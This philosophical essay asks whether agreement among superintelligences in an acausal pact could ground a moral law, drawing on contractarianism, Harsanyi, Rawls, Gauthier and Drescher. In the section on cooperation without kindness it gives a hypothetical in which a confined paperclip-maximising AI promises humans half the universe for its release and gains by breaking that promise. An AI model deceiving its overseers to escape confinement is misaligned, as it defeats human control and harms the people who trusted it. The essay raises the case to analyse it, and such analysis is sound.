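Each civilisation has a favourite plan. The next table shows how well each plan serves each civilisation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the plan's total under each set of weights. For example, the Hermit's plan scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.84 when weighted by power.

| | Hermit | Swarm | Council | By power | Per civilisation | Per mind |
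|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermit's plan | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.84** | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Swarm's plan | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.47 | **0.99** |
| Council's plan | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.62 | **0.73** | 0.60 |

Each set of weights picks a different plan, and stability does not help us choose between them, because all three plans are fixed points. Suppose everyone gets only 0.1 if anyone refuses to join. All three plans give everybody at least 0.2, so whichever plan the civilisations expect, none of them gains by refusing.

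Facts about power could narrow the choice. If the Hermit could get 0.5 by staying out, it would refuse the Swarm's plan, which gives it 0.2, but would still accept either of the others. Only the Hermit's strength has ruled out the Swarm's plan, so anyone who concludes from this that the plan was unfair has assumed that strength ought to count.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* (1996) describes a similar point that Russell Hardin made about Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes could plausibly argue that everyone would agree to have a government, because life under almost any government is better than anarchy. But they might still disagree about whether the government should fund the arts. Likewise, Alexander's claim that joining the pact is always better than staying out could be true of all three plans at once.

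Alexander suggests that giving more weight to the weak could also make the pact's calculation simpler. But simplicity is a poor reason for choosing those weights, since ignoring everyone except the Hermit would be even simpler.

Counting per mind, which may sound fair, depends on what we count as a separate mind. If the Hermit copied itself until there were 10,000 of it, its weight would rise from 0.1 percent to about 91 percent, and its own plan would win. Anyone who thinks this would be cheating is relying on a view about fairness that doesn't come from the counting method.

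A veil of ignorance does not settle the matter either. John Harsanyi supposed that people behind a veil would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the rules with the highest average utility. This approach favours the Swarm's plan if you could be any of the original 1,010 minds with equal probability, but the Council's if you could be any of the three civilisations with equal probability. Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Someone who applied a similar rule to these scores would also choose the Council's plan, because nobody gets less than 0.6 from it. All these people reason impartially from the same facts, but they disagree about what the veil should hide and how cautious to be behind it.

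### The substitution test

One way to check an argument for a hidden moral premise is to keep every step and change only what the parties want. If agreement among superintelligences is enough to make a law moral, it should be enough no matter what they agree on.

Suppose the pact has 100 members with equal weights. Ninety want to relieve suffering and ten want paperclips, and each unit of resources can serve either goal equally well. The merged agent spends everything on relieving suffering, and we may be happy to call its goal the moral law. But if ninety members want paperclips and ten want to relieve suffering, the same predictions, handshakes and veil lead the merged agent to spend everything on paperclips, and hardly anyone would call that goal the moral law.

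A defender could accept the result and say that if most minds want paperclips, it is right to make them. This is consistent, but it is a moral view, and few people would have held it in advance. The defender could instead say that unconscious machines don't count as parties, which seems more plausible but is also a moral view.

He could also predict that paperclip makers will be rare. Issa Rice's notes on *The Hour I First Believed* give a reason to doubt this, since many civilisations may make mistakes with their AIs' goals. But the argument fails even if the prediction is right, because the pact would then get its moral goal from the moral goals its members had when they joined.

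The argument's prediction about what agents will do does not assume the moral conclusion. Ninety paperclip makers would gain from merging just as ninety humanitarians would, so someone who only wants to predict how superintelligences will behave can ignore the objection.

In one online exchange about trade across universes, a writer argued that most of the values superintelligences bring to the trade come from social species. On this account, the strange goals of badly designed AIs are small and cancel each other out, so the trade tends towards a single utility function. Because any sufficiently intelligent agent could work out this function, the writer concluded that moral realism is true. A critic replied that the writer had tacitly assumed that the multiverse constrains morality enough for there to be one answer. The critic expected chaos, with local bubbles in which some moral system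 prevailed.

The factual dispute depends partly on how scattered the strange goals are. These goals don't cancel out, since making paperclips is not the opposite of making thumbtacks. Suppose a merged agent has linear goals, the values of social species have 40 percent of the weight, and a unit of resources serves every goal equally well. The agent will pursue only the social values if the other 60 percent is spread over 600 kinds of trinket with 0.1 percent each, but it will make only paperclips if they have the whole 60 percent.

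The writer thought that simulations could settle the question and suggested calling this "moral science". Simulations might show which goal has the most weight. But if that goal turned out to be making paperclips, finding this single utility function would answer the critic without showing what is right. The writer needs a moral premise to call the winning goal "correct", as well as the factual premise that the critic spotted.

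### Cooperation without kindness

One supporter of functional decision theory has argued at length against the hope that the right decision theory would make a superintelligence generous whatever its goals. Agents who follow functional decision theory cooperate when this gets them more of what they want, not because they value cooperation itself. They take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if someone filled the opaque box without trying to predict their choice, and they defect in a prisoner's dilemma if their opponent is a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

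Suppose people have locked up an AI that wants paperclips, and it offers them half the universe if they let it out. They cannot really tell what it will do, but they guess a 50 percent chance that it will keep its word. This gives them an expected quarter of the universe, which sounds better than waiting for someone else to build a worse AI, so they release it. They would also have released a treacherous AI, because it would have looked the same to them. The AI therefore gains nothing by keeping its word, and gets twice as many paperclips by breaking it. To make a real bargain, they would need to understand the AI well enough for their decision to depend on what it would actually do.

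Kind civilisations elsewhere might make paperclips for the AI in exchange for sparing us. But they might do more good with the same resources by supporting happy lives in places where no paperclip maker is in charge. Some critics of this pessimistic view agree that we shouldn't expect a large share of the universe, but think that an AI might spend a tiny fraction of its resources on us. Such a trade would depend on somebody already caring what happened to us, because decision theory can help kind agents get what they want from unkind ones but doesn't make agents kind.

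### Agreement as the basis of morality

Contractarians can reply that moral rules simply are the rules that rational people would agree to, so the step from "agreed" to "right" needs no hidden premise. David Gauthier gave the most influential modern version of this view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that he wanted to answer people who ask why they should be moral at all. He therefore could not assume that the parties to the agreement cared about morality or about each other.

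Gauthier argued that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, someone who pursues her own interests but keeps her agreements with people disposed to keep theirs. Others will trust her, so she can join ventures closed to cheats. Michael Moehler objects that this builds morality into the account of rationality. In 2013 Gauthier revised the theory so that rational cooperators leave no benefits of cooperation unclaimed and choose the outcome in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible. A party's proportionate gain is its actual gain divided by the most it could have gained.

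Each of the three civilisations gets 0.1 without a deal and could get at most 1, so the most it could gain is 0.9. Under the Council's plan, the Hermit and the Swarm each gain 0.5, or 56 percent of that maximum, and the Council gains the full 0.9. Under either of the other plans, two civilisations gain only 0.1, or 11 percent. Gauthier's rule therefore selects the Council's plan.

The rule may be unfair because it starts from what each party would get without a deal, and a ruthless party can make that worse for others. Suppose a shopkeeper earns 100 a week, and a gang threatens to ruin her business so that she earns only 10. If they bargain from there, the rule splits the remaining 90 equally. She ends up with 55 and the gang with 45, and both do better than if the gang had carried out its threat. Rawls called this sort of result "to each according to his threat advantage" and denied that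 it was fair.

Gauthier excludes such bargains with a condition he adapted from John Locke, that nobody may start from a position they reached by making others worse off. Without the gang's threat, the shopkeeper already has her 100, so there is nothing to bargain about. But this condition looks like a moral rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is unclear what the agreement contributes if contractarians need moral rules before it, and that the result may not be moral if they do without them.

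Gauthier answers that the condition is prudent, because people will not reliably keep agreements they were forced into. This is a good point about shopkeepers, who may go to the police as soon as they dare, but it is much weaker for a value handshake. Once the weaker AI has rewritten itself to want the compromise, it no longer wants to break the deal, however unfair the threat that led to it.

Contractarians also disagree about symmetry, the assumption that bargainers in the same position will hold out for the same amount. Nash's solution and its main rivals rely on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Thrasher argued in 2014 that the assumption does not fit the traditional model of the social contract and that one can reject it without being irrational. *Bargaining and the Impartiality of the Social Contract* (Thoma 2015) offers a way to derive symmetry without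 moral assumptions. If this works, two civilisations with the same resources and the same alternatives should agree on equal terms. The derivation would not settle how to treat the Hermit and the Council, which are in very different positions.

Rawls avoids the charge of hiding a moral assumption by stating his moral premise at the start, so people who disagree with him know which premise to dispute. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) discusses his view that we should measure the gains from cooperation against an equal division. Rawls rejected measuring them against what people happen to own in a society where luck has made property very unequal, because earlier injustices would then affect the result.

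Contractarians face a further problem with beings who have nothing to offer, because they think it irrational to treat the truly powerless as equals when nobody else benefits. Other parties might protect such beings indirectly. If Bob will make a deal with Jane only if she recognises a duty not to harm his dog, Rosko, the deal protects Rosko, but only because Bob is fond of him. Alexander's pact protects ordinary mortals in a similar way. His first reason for thinking it would protect them is that altruistic species will have created many of its members. If fewer members had such creators, the pact would protect mortals less, but it's hard to believe that mortals would then matter less.

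Even parties who could bargain may wonder why an agreement they never made should matter to them. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement does not bind anyone. Contractarians usually answer that they imagine an agreement to find out what we have reason to accept, and do not treat it as a promise. This works only if we share, or could share, the imagined parties' reasons. An AI may join the pact because other universes will then contain more paperclips, but that gives a human no reason to follow the pact's law.

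### Drescher's golden rule

The AI researcher Gary Drescher (2009) makes a more modest attempt to get from acausal reasoning to ethics in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He suggests that such reasoning could support something like the golden rule.

Drescher begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Drescher's case for cooperating is the superrational one, so Binmore's objection applies to it too. But with these payoffs, an evidential theorist would cooperate with any player more than about 50.5 percent likely to make the same choice as her, compared with 71 percent in the game with the caps.

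As in Oesterheld's proposal, the person you help need not be the one who helps you. Drescher thinks you should help even if you already know someone has helped you. He compares this to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which he would take only the box with the million dollars, even though he could see the money was already there.

Drescher says that the decision to help is "still ultimately grounded in your own goals", so he is not hiding a moral premise there. He also admits that he assumes ideal rationality and has no formal theory of what would be true if you acted differently. But he describes the result as essentially ethical, which goes further than his argument does.

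Suppose two burglars who have never met each decide whether to leave a ladder where the other can find it. They reason in the same way, so both leave a ladder, and both rob more houses. Each has treated the other as he would like to be treated. But the householders' decisions do not match the burglars', so Drescher's reasoning gives the burglars no reason to leave the householders alone. The ordinary golden rule does give them a reason, because they would not want to be robbed themselves.

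Some people would be content to drop the word "ethical" and claim only that agents with certain goals have reason to act in certain ways. This completely answers the charge that the argument assumes a moral premise, since a conclusion with no moral content doesn't need one. But people with other goals can ignore the conclusion. If you care only about your own universe, the fact that a pact would benefit those who care about all universes gives you no reason to join it.

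### Agreement as evidence

A moral realist can instead treat agreement as evidence about morality. Alien mathematicians would probably discover the prime numbers, and their agreement with ours that 7 is prime would be evidence that both were right, though it wouldn't be what makes 7 prime. If there are moral facts too, minds everywhere might recognise them, and we could learn what the facts are from what those minds agree on.

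The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the minds were to agree anyway. Suppose you are 50 percent confident that a norm is correct, and think that if it is, there is a 90 percent chance that distant minds will converge on it. If there would be only a 10 percent chance of their converging on it when it was incorrect, learning that they have converged should raise your confidence to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 percent.

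But if the norm is so useful that there would be an 80 percent chance of convergence even if it were incorrect, your confidence should rise only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 percent.

Members of the universal pact join because they expect to gain from it. They would agree on its law whether or not it was right, so their agreement is almost no evidence that it is. It would be more interesting if distant minds accepted norms that disadvantaged them and offered nothing in return.

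The realist also has to assume that superintelligences are good at recognising moral facts. The ability to predict and plan may or may not help with this, since a mind can be very good at making paperclips without ever considering whether it should make them. The assumption is a bridge premise, and a realist who states it openly has not hidden it in the argument but still has to defend it.

### Is policy-level reasoning neutral?

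Alexander's case for protecting the weak relies on counterfactual mugging, and so on policy-level reasoning, which tells agents to set aside some of what they know. An agent that sets aside the result of a coin toss will pay the $5. If it also sets aside its knowledge of its own strength, it will help the weak, and if it sets aside its knowledge of its goals as well, it will serve everyone's. The agent becomes more impartial as it ignores more, so an arguer can make the conclusion as impartial as he likes by deciding how much the agent must ignore, even though the theory may look like a technical one that every rational agent would accept.

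Gauthier proposed a stricter standard in his 1994 article "Assure and Threaten", which MacIntosh (2022) discusses. He held that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never had the intention. The passenger in the desert should still pay the driver, because he would have died if he had never intended to pay. But if a farmer threatens to burn down his neighbour's barn and the neighbour ignores him, the farmer should not carry out the threat, because he would go to prison and be worse off than if he had never intended to burn the barn.

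In counterfactual mugging, the coin has already landed heads. If you pay, you will have $5 less than if you had never intended to pay, so by Gauthier's standard you should refuse. A superintelligence that knows it is strong could give a similar reason for not helping the weak, since a generous policy leaves it worse off than if it had never adopted one. Gauthier and the defenders of updateless decision theory therefore agree about the desert rescue but disagree about whether such a superintelligence should help the weak, which is the step Alexander needs.

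Asking which agents do better doesn't help, because the answer depends on when we ask. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes a strategy that was best given what the agent knew when choosing it from one that turns out best. Paying the $5 was the best policy before the toss, but refusing turns out better if the coin lands heads. The essay also denies that agents who do well by acausal standards will necessarily acquire more resources than others.

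One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares doubts that there is any fact about what would be true in a logically impossible world. If there isn't, people who reason about such worlds have to stipulate an answer, and different stipulations could favour different members of a pact.

The passenger in the desert can adopt policy-level reasoning for entirely selfish reasons, so the reasoning does not itself assume a moral theory. But the strong superintelligence, unlike the passenger, already has its resources, and it is generous only if it chooses to reason as though it might have been weak. Most people who find that choice attractive probably do so because it seems fair, in which case fairness is one of their premises and they should state it.
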